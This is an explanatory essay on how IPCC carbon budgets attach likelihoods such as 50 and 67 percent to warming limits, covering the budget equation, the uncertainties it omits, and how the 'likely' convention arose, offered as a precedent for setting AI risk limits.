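# Carbon budgets with stated likelihoods as a precedent for AI risk limits

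## What does a carbon budget with a 50 or 67 percent chance say?

A carbon budget is the largest net amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can emit while keeping global warming to a given level with a given probability. "Net" means that CO2 people deliberately remove from the air is subtracted from what they emit. This definition comes from *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, which opens the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Researchers count a total carbon budget from the start of the industrial era and a remaining carbon budget from a recent date, both in billions of tonnes of CO2 (GtCO2). The world emits a little over 40 GtCO2 a year.

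The "given level" is a warming limit, the most that people intend to let the global average temperature rise above its 1850–1900 level. That period is the earliest with good enough temperature records across the globe, so scientists use it to approximate the pre-industrial climate. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

Speed limits and fishing quotas are usually set without stating how likely they are to achieve their purpose. A carbon budget is incomplete without that probability, because the budget for the same warming limit can be 300 GtCO2 or 900 GtCO2, depending on the probability chosen.

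### Why warming follows the total of CO2 emitted

Plants and soils have taken up about a third of the CO2 that people have released since 1750, and the ocean has taken up about a quarter. The remaining 45 percent or so is still in the air, where it traps heat. These figures come from Canadell, Monteiro and colleagues, in *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, the chapter on carbon budgets in the 2021 report.

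A tonne of CO2 emitted this year adds about as much warming as a tonne emitted decades ago, because two effects nearly cancel. Each additional tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before it. But as total emissions grow, the ocean becomes less able to absorb carbon and heat, so more of each new tonne stays in the air and more of the trapped heat stays near the surface.

The date of an emission also matters little because temperature responds to a large pulse of CO2 within about ten years, and the warming then persists. If net emissions fell to zero, the best estimate is that past CO2 would cause no further warming or cooling, with an uncertainty of about 0.2°C either way. Methane, by contrast, breaks down within about a decade, so the warming it causes depends on how much people emit each year, and a running total would be a poor guide to it.

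Climate scientists call this ratio, the warming per 1,000 GtCO2 emitted, the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE). Allan and colleagues put it at 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. At the central value, one year of present emissions adds a little under 0.02°C, and the roughly 2,390 GtCO2 that people emitted between 1850 and 2019 adds about 1.1°C. The best estimate of all human-caused warming by 2010–2019 is 1.07°C. The two figures match partly by luck, because the 1.07°C also includes warming from methane and other gases and cooling from aerosols (fine particles, mostly from pollution), which largely offset each other.

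Canadell and colleagues drew on complex Earth system models, simpler models and theoretical equations, and concluded that warming rises in a straight line with cumulative CO2 emissions (that is, TCRE stays constant) up to at least 5,500 GtCO2, more than twice the total so far. They were much less confident that this relationship would hold if the world removed more CO2 than it emitted for many decades.

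A finite budget follows directly. If every tonne adds warming and the warming does not fade, then any warming limit corresponds to some maximum total of CO2, and emissions must reach net zero by the time people have used it up. In its simplest form:

remaining budget ≈ warming still allowed ÷ TCRE

Suppose that 0.45°C of warming were still allowed and CO2 were the only influence on the climate. With a TCRE of 0.45°C, the budget would be 1,000 GtCO2. With the low value of 0.27°C it would be about 1,670 GtCO2, and with the high value of 0.63°C about 710. This is the core of the published calculation, which also deducts warming from other gases and makes several further adjustments.

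The exact TCRE is unknown, so researchers can't determine the exact budget. But for any amount of CO2, they can calculate the probability that the TCRE is low enough to keep warming within the limit, and this probability is the likelihood attached to the budget.

### The IPCC's figures for 1.5°C

Canadell and colleagues published carbon budgets for twelve levels of warming and five likelihoods, counted from 1 January 2020. Their budgets for 1.5°C are below. The last line shows each budget divided by 40 GtCO2, roughly the yearly emissions at the time.

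| Chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining carbon budget (GtCO2) | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| Years of emissions at 40 GtCO2 a year | 22.5 | 16 | 12.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The 67 percent budget for 1.5°C is a net 400 billion tonnes of CO2, counted from the start of 2020 until global net CO2 emissions reach zero. If people emit that much, and cut methane and other pollutants about as deeply as scenarios with net zero CO2 usually assume, there are two chances in three that human-caused warming stays within 1.5°C this century.

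The 67 percent describes uncertainty about how the Earth would respond if people emitted a fixed amount of CO2. The entry does not forecast how much they will emit, so someone who is certain that the world will emit far more than 400 GtCO2 can accept it without contradiction. The chance that warming will in fact stay within 1.5°C also depends on politics, technology and economics, and the IPCC's budget table does not estimate it.

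The entry also does not apply to single years. Natural variability can raise or lower the global temperature in any one year by about 0.25°C, and the budgets exclude it, so one year above 1.5°C does not prove that the world has missed the limit. The entry does not show how far warming would go in the third of cases where it exceeds the limit. The 67 percent covers only part of the scientific uncertainty, mainly the uncertainty about TCRE.

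A higher chance of staying within the warming limit requires a smaller budget. Moving from a 50 to a 67 percent chance lowers the budget by 100 GtCO2, or two and a half years of emissions at 40 GtCO2 a year. Going from 17 to 33 percent reduces it by 250 GtCO2, while going from 67 to 83 percent reduces it by only 100. Most of this difference arises because the formula above divides by TCRE, so a TCRE below the central estimate raises the budget by more than one equally far above it lowers it.

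The amounts are now out of date, because emissions have continued and the estimates have changed. In 2026, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, a web page of yearly updates by climate researchers, listed 130 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C and 30 GtCO2 for an 83 percent chance.

A 50 percent budget can also mean two things to a government that adopts it. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London and a lead author of the IPCC chapter, described both in a 2021 guest post for the blog RealClimate, *A deep dive into the IPCC's updated carbon budget numbers*. If governments design their policies around 500 GtCO2, he wrote, warming will exceed 1.5°C in one case out of two. Alternatively, in one case out of two, governments will have to tighten those policies over the coming decades if they mean to keep warming to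 1.5°C.

The arithmetic is the same in both descriptions, but they have different consequences if the Earth proves more sensitive than the central estimate. Keeping to the original budget would then let the temperature rise past the limit, so a government committed to the limit must shrink its budget.

Tightening the budget later works only if scientists recognise the climate's higher sensitivity in time and there are still emissions left to cut. The 50 percent does not include these conditions. If the true budget is 300 GtCO2 and the world learns this after emitting 400, no tightening can prevent warming above 1.5°C. People could then only accept the extra warming or remove CO2 from the air to bring the temperature back down later, a course climate researchers call overshoot. By the IPCC's figures, there is about a one in six chance that the true budget is below 300 GtCO2.

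### Likelihood and confidence

In everyday English, "likely" and "confident" shade into each other. IPCC authors keep them apart, under rules that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, wrote for the assessment of 2013–2014 and that the 2021 report still followed. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and each term on the scale has a numerical range:

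| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more |
| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely | 66% or more |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95 percent probability is both "likely" and "very likely". A 67 percent budget is, by convention, at the very bottom of the "likely" range. A reader who hears that a budget will "likely" keep warming below 1.5°C could easily assume the odds are better than two in three.

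Mastrandrea and colleagues pointed out that people take a 10 percent chance of dying more seriously than a 90 percent chance of surviving, and they advised authors to consider stating probabilities both ways. The IPCC's budget table gives only the chance of staying within the temperature limit. The 67 percent budget leaves a one-in-three chance of exceeding that limit, and the 50 percent budget leaves an even chance.

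The IPCC uses "confidence" to mean a verbal rating of the evidence behind a finding, in five steps from "very low" to "very high". Authors base the rating on the quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. The guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues tells them not to treat it as a probability. For example, someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can give heads a 50 percent likelihood with very high confidence, while a person who has never seen the coin and suspects a trick might also answer "50 percent" with hardly any evidence. The guidance forbids authors from writing "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know.

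Each carbon budget has a stated likelihood, and Canadell and colleagues gave the estimates medium confidence overall. They considered the evidence for TCRE robust and had high confidence in the range of past warming, but they were less sure how the climate will respond to gases other than CO2 and to feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. Under the 2010 guidance, authors may omit the confidence rating when it is high or very high, so a likelihood without a rating in an IPCC report implies strong evidence. The carbon budgets did not meet that standard. A "67 percent chance" of staying within 1.5°C is therefore a probability based on evidence of medium strength. For climate stabilization beyond this century, Canadell and colleagues would lower the confidence rating to very low.

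### What physics supplies and what someone must choose

Better evidence could improve every number in the table, but people would still have to choose which column to use. Rogelj says that anyone who picks a budget has to make two normative choices, the warming level and the likelihood of staying below it. How deeply the world will cut methane and other non-CO2 emissions is a further choice, and it can change the budget by 220 GtCO2 or more. Canadell and colleagues wrote that science can inform these decisions but they "ultimately represent subjective choices".

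Whether a carbon budget is cautious or reckless depends on both normative choices: the temperature limit and the required likelihood, meaning the chance of meeting it that someone has decided to demand. In the 2021 table, the same 900 GtCO2 gives an 83 percent chance of keeping warming to 2°C and a 17 percent chance of keeping it to 1.5°C.

Readers can easily lose sight of that decision once the numbers are in print. A reader's comment under Rogelj's post reproduces a Twitter exchange in which a critic accused him of legitimising another 500 GtCO2 of emissions by calling them consistent with 1.5°C at 50 percent. Rogelj replied that the IPCC's task is to assess the risks of climate change as fully and openly as possible. His answer describes the table correctly, since the IPCC listed five likelihoods and recommended none of them. But the critic had a point, because people can mistake the middle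 column, with its round number and even odds, for a recommendation.

Scientists can use physics to calculate a carbon budget for each likelihood, but people with the authority to decide must choose the warming limit and the required likelihood. People who set limits on AI risk face a similar decision. After they fix the highest probability of a stated harm that they will accept, they must still decide how sure they need to be, given the available evidence, that a system stays below it. Carbon budgets are among the few global limits that experts publish with the chance of meeting them, and more than a decade of experience shows how scientists, governments and courts use such numbers.

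## How is the budget for each likelihood calculated, and which uncertainties does it cover?

A rough carbon budget is the warming still allowed divided by TCRE. It is rough because methane and other pollutants also change the temperature, past CO2 may go on warming the planet after emissions stop, and thawing ground may release more carbon. *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets* (Rogelj, Forster and colleagues, 2019) combined corrections for these effects in one equation. At the time, published budgets for the same warming limit differed widely, often because researchers had defined or measured things differently. The equation let researchers trace a difference to a particular term. Canadell and colleagues used it for the carbon budgets in the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report*, the 2021 report on the physical science, and climate researchers still use it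 for their yearly updates.

Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*, wrote the equation with recent emissions as a separate term:

remaining budget = (warming limit − warming so far − future non-CO2 warming − zero emissions commitment) ÷ TCRE − Earth system feedbacks − recent emissions

The terms inside the brackets are in degrees, and together they give the warming that future CO2 may still cause. The last two terms are in tonnes of CO2.

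### The terms of the equation

The warming limit and the warming so far must refer to the same baseline period and the same measure of global temperature. Some researchers average air temperatures over the whole globe, while others combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at the sea surface. Rogelj and colleagues reported that the choice of measure can change estimated warming by about 10 percent, and the budget by more than 400 GtCO2. They recommended using air temperature throughout, as the IPCC did in 2021. "Warming so far" includes only human-caused warming, averaged over the latest decade.

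Future non-CO2 warming is the temperature change that methane, nitrous oxide, aerosols and other agents will cause between that decade and the time when net CO2 emissions reach zero. Researchers estimate it by running emissions scenarios from economic models through simple climate models. The result is usually positive, even in scenarios with deep cuts. Burning coal and oil releases aerosols that cool the planet, so burning less reveals warming that greenhouse gases have already caused. Nobody has found a way to eliminate methane from farming entirely, either. Lamboll and colleagues estimate future non-CO2 warming at 0.13°C in scenarios that keep total warming to 1.5°C and 0.22°C in scenarios that keep it to 2°C.

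Researchers have usually measured this warming at the date of net zero CO2, but the global temperature may peak at a different time. When Lamboll and colleagues measured it at the peak instead, counting only scenarios that reach net zero, the 50 percent budget for 1.5°C fell by 50 GtCO2, or 16 percent. They recommended this method because the peak determines whether a scenario exceeds the limit.

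The zero emissions commitment is any further warming or cooling that past CO2 causes after net emissions reach zero. If it is positive, it uses up part of the allowed warming. Its best estimate is zero, so it doesn't change the central budget estimate, but it is still uncertain.

Earth system feedbacks are natural processes that most climate models leave out, chiefly the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. The IPCC estimated that these feedbacks reduce the budget by 26 GtCO2 for each further degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 97 GtCO2. (In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the centre.) The standard deviation is nearly four times the estimate, so the feedbacks might even enlarge the budget.

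Average warming over a decade roughly matches the warming at its midpoint, so the rest of the equation gives a budget counted from that midpoint. Researchers then subtract the recent-emissions term, which is the CO2 that people have emitted since then.

### The 2026 budgets, step by step

The latest budgets come from Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, which appeared in June. They count from the start of 2026. For a 1.5°C limit, the authors used 1.24°C of human-caused warming in 2016–2025, 0.10°C of future non-CO2 warming and a zero emissions commitment of zero. That leaves 0.16°C for CO2:

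1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16°C

At the central TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, this amount of warming corresponds to about 360 GtCO2:

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 356 GtCO2

People had already emitted 213 GtCO2 between the middle of the decade and the end of 2025, and the authors deducted another 7 GtCO2 for feedbacks:

356 − 213 − 7 = 136 GtCO2

The published figure is 130 GtCO2. Rounding could explain the difference, because the inputs above have only two decimal places and 0.01°C corresponds to 22 GtCO2 at the central TCRE.

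The budget for any other likelihood is calculated in the same way, using a different value for the TCRE. The upper end of the TCRE's likely range, 0.63°C, is the 83rd percentile, so there is an 83 percent chance the true value is no higher. In a normal distribution with this range, the 67th percentile is about 0.53°C.

| Likelihood of keeping to 1.5°C | TCRE (°C per 1,000 GtCO2) | 0.16°C ÷ TCRE (GtCO2) | After subtracting 220 | Published budget |
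|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 356 | 136 | 130 |
| 67% | 0.53 | 302 | 82 | 80 |
| 83% | 0.63 | 254 | 34 | 30 |

All three results agree with the published budgets to within 6 GtCO2. The last row means that if people emit about another 30 GtCO2 and TCRE is 0.63°C, warming will just reach the limit. If TCRE is lower, warming will stay below the limit.

Forster and colleagues published budgets for six warming limits and seven likelihoods. Four of the limits are below, in GtCO2 from the start of 2026:

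| Warming limit | 10% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 480 | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.6°C | 840 | 630 | 430 | 320 | 240 | 170 | 130 |
| 1.7°C | 1,210 | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

At the 2025 emission rate of 42 GtCO2 a year, the 50 percent budget for 1.5°C would run out in a little over three years. Climate Change Tracker expected that budget to run out in 2029 and the 83 percent budget during 2026. Forster and colleagues also estimated from the current rate of warming that human-caused warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030. The two dates can differ, partly because the budget allows for future non-CO2 warming.

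This close to the limit, small changes in temperature have a large effect on the budget. Raising the limit from 1.5°C to 1.6°C adds 190 GtCO2 at 50 percent likelihood, more than the whole budget for 1.5°C. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) gave a 1.5°C budget of 170 GtCO2, estimated by the Global Carbon Project, another international research group. A difference of less than 0.02°C in estimated past warming would be enough to produce the 40 GtCO2 gap between the two groups' budgets.

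### What the percentages cover

The likelihoods in the 2026 table reflect uncertainty in TCRE alone. Forster and colleagues held every other term at its best estimate.

The range of TCRE is partly a matter of expert judgement. The IPCC derived it from the warming by the time CO2 in the air has doubled and the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the air. It put the first at 1.8°C, with a likely range of 1.4°C to 2.2°C, and the second at 53 percent, give or take 6 percentage points. Those 6 points are double the spread it had found among climate models. Combining the two quantities gave a 90 percent chance that TCRE lies between 0.27°C and 0.63°C.

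The authors then reasoned that this calculation did not cover every part of the Earth system, so they kept the same two numbers but called them the likely range, meaning one with roughly a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. Without this change, 0.63°C would have been the 95th percentile, and the 30 GtCO2 budget would have a likelihood of 95 percent instead of 83. The published percentages therefore include some allowance for processes that scientists have not yet captured, but the size of that allowance is a judgement.

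They also assumed that TCRE follows a normal distribution. Some studies favour a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of high values. A lognormal distribution with the same likely range would raise the 2021 budgets by 12 percent at the 50 percent likelihood and by 2 percent at 83 percent. A normal distribution also implies a chance of just under 1 percent that TCRE is negative, which would mean that CO2 cools the planet. Lamboll and colleagues replaced those impossible values with very small positive ones, and the budgets they checked for 1.5°C changed by 8 GtCO2 or less. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainties that the stated likelihoods omit.

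### What the percentages leave out

In 2021, the IPCC listed the main omitted uncertainties in separate columns beside the budgets. Rogelj and colleagues had rated how well scientists understood most of them in 2019. The table below combines the list with those ratings.

| Source of variation | Effect on the budget (GtCO2) | Level of understanding in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming so far | ±550 | Medium to high |
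| Zero emissions commitment | ±420 | Low |
| Climate response to non-CO2 emissions | at least ±220 | Low to medium |
| Future non-CO2 emissions | at least ±220 | Medium |
| Recent CO2 emissions | ±20 | Not rated |

The first four figures are temperature uncertainties divided by the central TCRE, which is 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2. For example, the zero emissions commitment has a standard deviation of 0.19°C, which converts to about 420 GtCO2. Each of the four figures is larger than the 50 percent budget for 1.5°C in 2026.

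Uncertainty about warming so far has the largest effect, even though scientists understand this quantity best. Its likely range in the 2026 update was 1.0°C to 1.5°C, so the upper end already reaches the 1.5°C limit. Lamboll and colleagues argued that part of this uncertainty matters less than it appears. Thermometer records from the nineteenth century are sparse, and the IPCC considers pre-industrial temperatures known only to within 0.2°C. But future damage depends on how hot the planet becomes, not on exactly how cool it was in 1850. Lamboll and colleagues therefore treated the old baseline as a question of definition, which scientists could largely settle by measuring from a recent period and adding a fixed amount for earlier warming. This would still leave doubt about how much of the measured warming people caused.

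The zero emissions commitment could be positive or negative. The spread of 0.19°C comes from a comparison of climate models over the 50 years after emissions stop, and most of those models did not include permafrost. If emissions decline gradually, much of the effect may appear before they reach zero, leaving a smaller change afterward. The IPCC ranked the sign and size of this term first among the research topics that would most improve carbon budgets.

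The climate's response to non-CO2 emissions is uncertain largely because nobody knows exactly how strongly aerosols cool the planet, and therefore how much warming will result as the air becomes cleaner. Lamboll and colleagues estimated a 50 percent budget for 1.5°C of 250 GtCO2, and found that this uncertainty alone gave a range of 160 to 280 GtCO2, so the budget could fall much further than it could rise.

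The central estimate accounts for poorly understood feedbacks by deducting 7 GtCO2, which is the IPCC's 26 GtCO2 per degree multiplied by the 0.26°C between 1.24°C and 1.5°C. Scaled the same way, the standard deviation is only about 25 GtCO2, but Rogelj and colleagues rated scientific understanding of these feedbacks as very low, the lowest rating in their list. The IPCC estimate also covers only this century, while some of the processes, such as permafrost thaw, continue for much longer.

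The remaining item, future non-CO2 emissions, depends mostly on what people choose to do. Forster and colleagues assumed that between 2020 and 2050 the world will cut methane by about 50 percent, nitrous oxide by about 20 percent and sulphur dioxide, which forms cooling aerosols, by about 80 percent. The budget could be about 200 GtCO2 higher or lower, depending on how much governments and companies actually cut. If it were 200 GtCO2 lower, every 2026 budget for 1.5°C at a likelihood of 50 percent or more would be negative.

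Cutting methane reduces warming and leaves a larger CO2 budget, but cutting sulphur pollution reduces cooling and leaves a smaller one. Lamboll and colleagues calculated the 1.5°C budget separately for different economic models and assumptions about population, technology and development. At the same 50 percent likelihood, the results ranged from 80 to 490 GtCO2.

### Why high likelihoods depend most on the omitted terms

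Lamboll and colleagues included the zero emissions commitment in their probabilities. For each warming limit, they drew ten million random sets of values for TCRE, the zero emissions commitment and the feedbacks, and calculated a budget from each set. The 90 percent budget, for instance, is the amount that 90 percent of those budgets equal or exceed.

They also changed one assumption at a time to see how far the budgets moved. Their standard calculation gave the zero emissions commitment a standard deviation of 0.19°C. The table shows how three changes to this term affected the budget for 1.5°C, in GtCO2:

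| Change to the zero emissions commitment | 50% budget | 66% budget | 90% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation raised to 0.3°C | −1 | −93 | −319 |
| Standard deviation lowered to zero | +4 | +102 | +327 |
| Only positive values counted | −123 | −43 | 0 |

In the first row, the wider spread raises the probability of strong warming and strong cooling after net zero equally, so the middle result hardly changes. But a 90 percent budget has to hold in all but the worst tenth of cases, and a wider spread makes those cases worse. The 2°C budgets follow the same pattern, with the wider spread lowering them by 4 GtCO2 at 50 percent, 70 at 66 percent and 221 at 90 percent.

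In the last row, Lamboll and colleagues ignore any cooling that CO2 causes after net zero, because it may come too late to lower the peak temperature. This cut the 50 percent budget by more than a third, the largest effect on that budget of any change in assumptions they tried. It did not affect the 90 percent budget, because the cases that determine that budget already involve further warming after net zero.

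A government that accepts a 50 percent likelihood can therefore almost ignore how wide the uncertainty is, provided that the best estimate is right. If it demands a 90 percent likelihood, the budget could change by more than 300 GtCO2 depending on how a single poorly understood term is treated.

The problem grows as warming approaches the limit. In the 2026 calculation, only 0.16°C remains for CO2, which is less than one standard deviation (0.19°C) of the zero emissions commitment. If the commitment were 0.06°C, the allowed warming would shrink to 0.10°C, which corresponds to about 220 GtCO2 at the central TCRE. The calculation subtracts the same amount for recent emissions and feedbacks, so the 50 percent budget would be zero. Given that standard deviation, the chance that the commitment is larger than 0.06°C is more than one in three.

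### What a negative budget means

Lamboll and colleagues estimated a 1.5°C budget of 250 GtCO2 at 50 percent likelihood and −170 GtCO2 at 83 percent, with the zero emissions commitment included. With TCRE as the only uncertainty, the same inputs would have given roughly +80 GtCO2 at 83 percent. Adding uncertainty about the response to other gases and aerosols lowered the 83 percent budget further, from −170 to −200 GtCO2.

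A budget of −170 GtCO2 at 83 percent means that people have already emitted too much CO2 for an 83 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C, even if they stopped immediately. To restore that chance, they would have to remove a net 170 GtCO2 from the air, and the temperature might exceed 1.5°C in the meantime.

The limit may still be within reach even when the budget for one likelihood is negative. The same calculation left 250 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance of staying within the limit, because accepting a lower likelihood allows a larger budget.

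The 2026 budgets for 1.5°C in the main table are all positive, and the smallest is 10 GtCO2, for a 90 percent likelihood. Forster and colleagues noted that budgets for low warming limits and high likelihoods turn negative when the calculation also includes the uncertainties in the zero emissions commitment, non-CO2 warming and feedbacks. In 2021, the IPCC saw only a small probability that the budget for 1.5°C was effectively zero.

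Negative budgets also depend on the assumption that removing a tonne of CO2 from the air cools the planet as much as emitting a tonne warms it. Forster and colleagues considered this reasonable for small amounts. For larger amounts, the symmetry weakens in some models, partly because the deep ocean responds slowly to both heat and carbon. One study cited by the IPCC found that TCRE was about 10 percent higher once removals exceeded emissions. If emissions exceed a budget by a large amount, people may therefore have to remove more CO2 than the excess.

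### A conditional probability

The published likelihoods are conditional on several assumptions. The 83 percent entry for 2026 means roughly that emitting another 30 GtCO2 gives an 83 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, assuming that human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over the past decade, other pollutants add 0.10°C, past CO2 causes no further warming after net zero, and the feedbacks are as small as estimated.

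The probabilities could be very different if they included every known uncertainty. A rough calculation shows the effect of adding just one. Suppose the zero emissions commitment is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.19°C, independently of TCRE, and everything else stays at its best estimate. The chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C then falls from 83 to about 60 percent for the 30 GtCO2 budget, and from 67 to about 55 percent for the 80 GtCO2 budget. It stays near 50 percent for the 130 GtCO2 budget and rises from 17 percent to about one in three for the 340 GtCO2 budget.

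On these assumptions, even stopping CO2 emissions at the start of 2026 would have given only a little over a 60 percent chance, so no positive budget would give a 67 percent chance. The calculation probably overstates the effect on peak warming, since some of the commitment may appear before net zero and some may come long after the peak. But it shows how much a stated likelihood can depend on what researchers include.

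One of the two reasons the IPCC gave for reporting the omitted terms separately is that the uncertainties are not all independent. If aerosols cool the planet more than scientists think, greenhouse gases must have caused more warming than estimated, and more of that warming will appear as the air gets cleaner. A calculation that treated the strength of past warming and the size of future non-CO2 warming as unrelated would misjudge how often both estimates are wrong together. In 2019, Rogelj and colleagues had called for research on this link and written that no formal method yet existed for combining all the uncertainties.

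The other reason is that some of the terms depend on human choices. Scientists can estimate the probability that TCRE is below 0.63°C because it has a true but unknown value. Methane emissions in 2045 have no such value yet, since they depend partly on laws that governments have not passed. Assigning probabilities to those laws would turn the budget into a political forecast, and a government could make the forecast wrong by acting on it.

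The ranges in the IPCC's separate columns are also of different kinds, so they cannot simply be added together. The range for the climate response to non-CO2 emissions covers 90 percent of the probability, while the range for the zero emissions commitment is one standard deviation. The spread across scenarios is not a probability range. Lamboll and colleagues later combined the main physical terms, apart from past warming, by treating them as independent, but their result is still conditional on human choices about other pollutants.

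Separate reporting lets governments see how much CO2 budget they would gain by cutting methane or lose by failing to, which a single combined percentage would hide. But it also makes the headline likelihood easy to mistake for the overall chance of success. Adding an uncertainty that is spread evenly around its best estimate pulls the likelihoods towards 50 percent. For any required likelihood above 50 percent, the published budget is therefore probably too large to give that overall chance of success, and the excess grows with the required likelihood.

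## Who chose 50 and 67 percent, and who disputed the choice?

No climate treaty specifies a required likelihood of staying within a warming limit. Governments agreed on the limits, and researchers and United Nations officials then had to attach likelihoods to phrases such as "below 2°C". They did most of this work between 2008 and 2011. Most of the likelihoods they chose match the boundaries of verbal terms on the IPCC's likelihood scale.

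### The first budgets with stated odds

*Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C* (Meinshausen et al., 2009) calculated how much CO2 people could emit between 2000 and 2049 for a given chance of exceeding 2°C. More than 100 countries had by then adopted a limit of 2°C or lower. The researchers ran each of about a thousand emissions scenarios through a simple climate model 600 times, varying the uncertain properties of the climate. They estimated the probability of exceeding 2°C as the share of runs that did so.

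| CO2 emitted in 2000–2049 (GtCO2) | Chance of exceeding 2°C | Range across other estimates of climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 886 | 20% | 8–37% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 10–42% |
| 1,158 | 33% | 16–51% |
| 1,437 | 50% | 29–70% |

The middle column uses a single estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the air. The team chose this estimate as an illustration because it closely resembled the IPCC's. For the last column, they repeated the calculation with other published estimates. The most pessimistic of these gives a 42 percent chance of exceeding 2°C for the budget labelled 25 percent.

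The paper's summary gave the budgets for a 25 and a 50 percent chance of failure. At the emission rate of the time, the world would have used up the smaller budget in 2027 and the larger in 2039, so accepting twice the chance of failure added twelve years.

Two of the authors, Malte Meinshausen and Bill Hare, explained the 25 percent chance of failure in a background note for journalists from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Twenty-six Questions and Answers* (2009). Asked what was special about that level, they answered "Frankly, not much", though it let them call success "likely" in the IPCC's sense. They declined to endorse any level, because choosing between a 1, 25 or 50 percent chance of failure is a value judgement that belongs to policymakers. But they were surprised that people in climate debates sometimes found a 50 percent risk acceptable. They wrote that people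 expect the chance of failure in nuclear safety, aviation or food safety to be well below one in a thousand.

A few months later the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a scientific body that advises the German government, based a treaty proposal on these results. Its *Solving the climate dilemma* (2009) called for a legally binding global budget for CO2 from fossil fuels, shared among countries by population. Governments would have to negotiate only four quantities: the start and end of the budget period, the reference year for population, and the probability of staying below 2°C, which the council thus treated as a political choice.

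One of the council's options allowed 600 GtCO2 for 2010–2050, with a 75 percent chance of staying below 2°C. The other allowed 750 GtCO2, with a 67 percent chance. The council started from the Meinshausen budgets for a 25 and a 33 percent chance of exceeding 2°C, then subtracted about 350 GtCO2 already emitted since 2000 and another 50 to 60 GtCO2 for future deforestation.

The choice affected every country's budget, since each would receive a fixed share of the total. At a 67 percent likelihood, the United States would have had 35 GtCO2, about six years of its emissions at the 2008 rate. At 75 percent, it would have had about 28 GtCO2, or four and a half years.

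WBGU was unusually open about its reasons for these levels. It argued that the precautionary principle and responsibility to future generations called for the highest possible probability. It described 75 and 67 percent as a compromise between what was scientifically necessary and what was politically and economically feasible. It wrote that in the 67 percent option "a greater climate risk is consciously accepted" to create more political leeway. It acknowledged that people would find odds between 50 and 90 percent completely unacceptable in traffic safety or the control of infectious diseases, but said environmental change had already gone too far for a properly precautionary policy.

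### How "below 2°C" became "likely"

In the Copenhagen Accord of December 2009, a group of governments aimed to hold warming below 2°C but did not state a probability of doing so. Countries then submitted pledges to cut their emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) asked modelling groups whether the pledges were enough, which the modellers could not answer without a likelihood of staying below 2°C.

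In February 2010, UNEP (2010) presented an emissions path with a "medium" likelihood, or at least a 50/50 chance, of staying below 2°C. In November, UNEP published *The Emissions Gap Report*, in which den Elzen, Hare and colleagues based their main result on a stricter benchmark, a "likely" chance, which they defined as greater than 66 percent. They defined a "medium" chance as 50 to 66 percent. They found that yearly emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2020 would have to be about 44 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent (a unit that converts other gases into CO2) for a likely chance of staying below 2°C, and that the pledges would leave emissions 5 to 9 billion tonnes above that level. This "emissions gap" became the subject of a yearly UNEP report.

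Hare was a lead author of this assessment and had co-written the note that found nothing special about 25 percent. The gap report took its definition of "likely" from the IPCC's scale. It also stressed that judging whether a path is feasible is subjective, since feasibility depends on technology, cost, politics and public acceptance.

A few weeks later, governments adopted the 2°C goal within the United Nations climate process. In the UNFCCC's *COP16 Cancun Agreement* (2010), they recognised that deep cuts in emissions were needed "so as to hold the increase in global average temperature below 2C". They also agreed to consider strengthening the goal to 1.5°C. They attached no likelihood to either figure, although in the paragraph just before the goal they repeated the IPCC's finding that most recent warming was "very likely" due to greenhouse gases from human activity.

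In Durban a year later, governments did borrow a likelihood term, noting with grave concern the gap between their pledges and emissions pathways with a "likely chance" of holding warming below 2°C or 1.5°C. *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2 °C* (Lamboll and Rogelj, 2026) traces how the 66 percent reading of the Cancún goal spread through documents like the Durban text. That reading also reached the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals of 2015 and later the scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA).

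Nobody in these documents seems to have argued that a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2°C was an acceptable risk. WBGU came closest to giving a reason, which was feasibility. Meinshausen and Hare chose a level that qualified as "likely" and said the choice was otherwise arbitrary. The UNEP assessors then made "likely" their main benchmark. On this evidence, 66 percent became the standard because it is the lowest probability that IPCC authors may call "likely".

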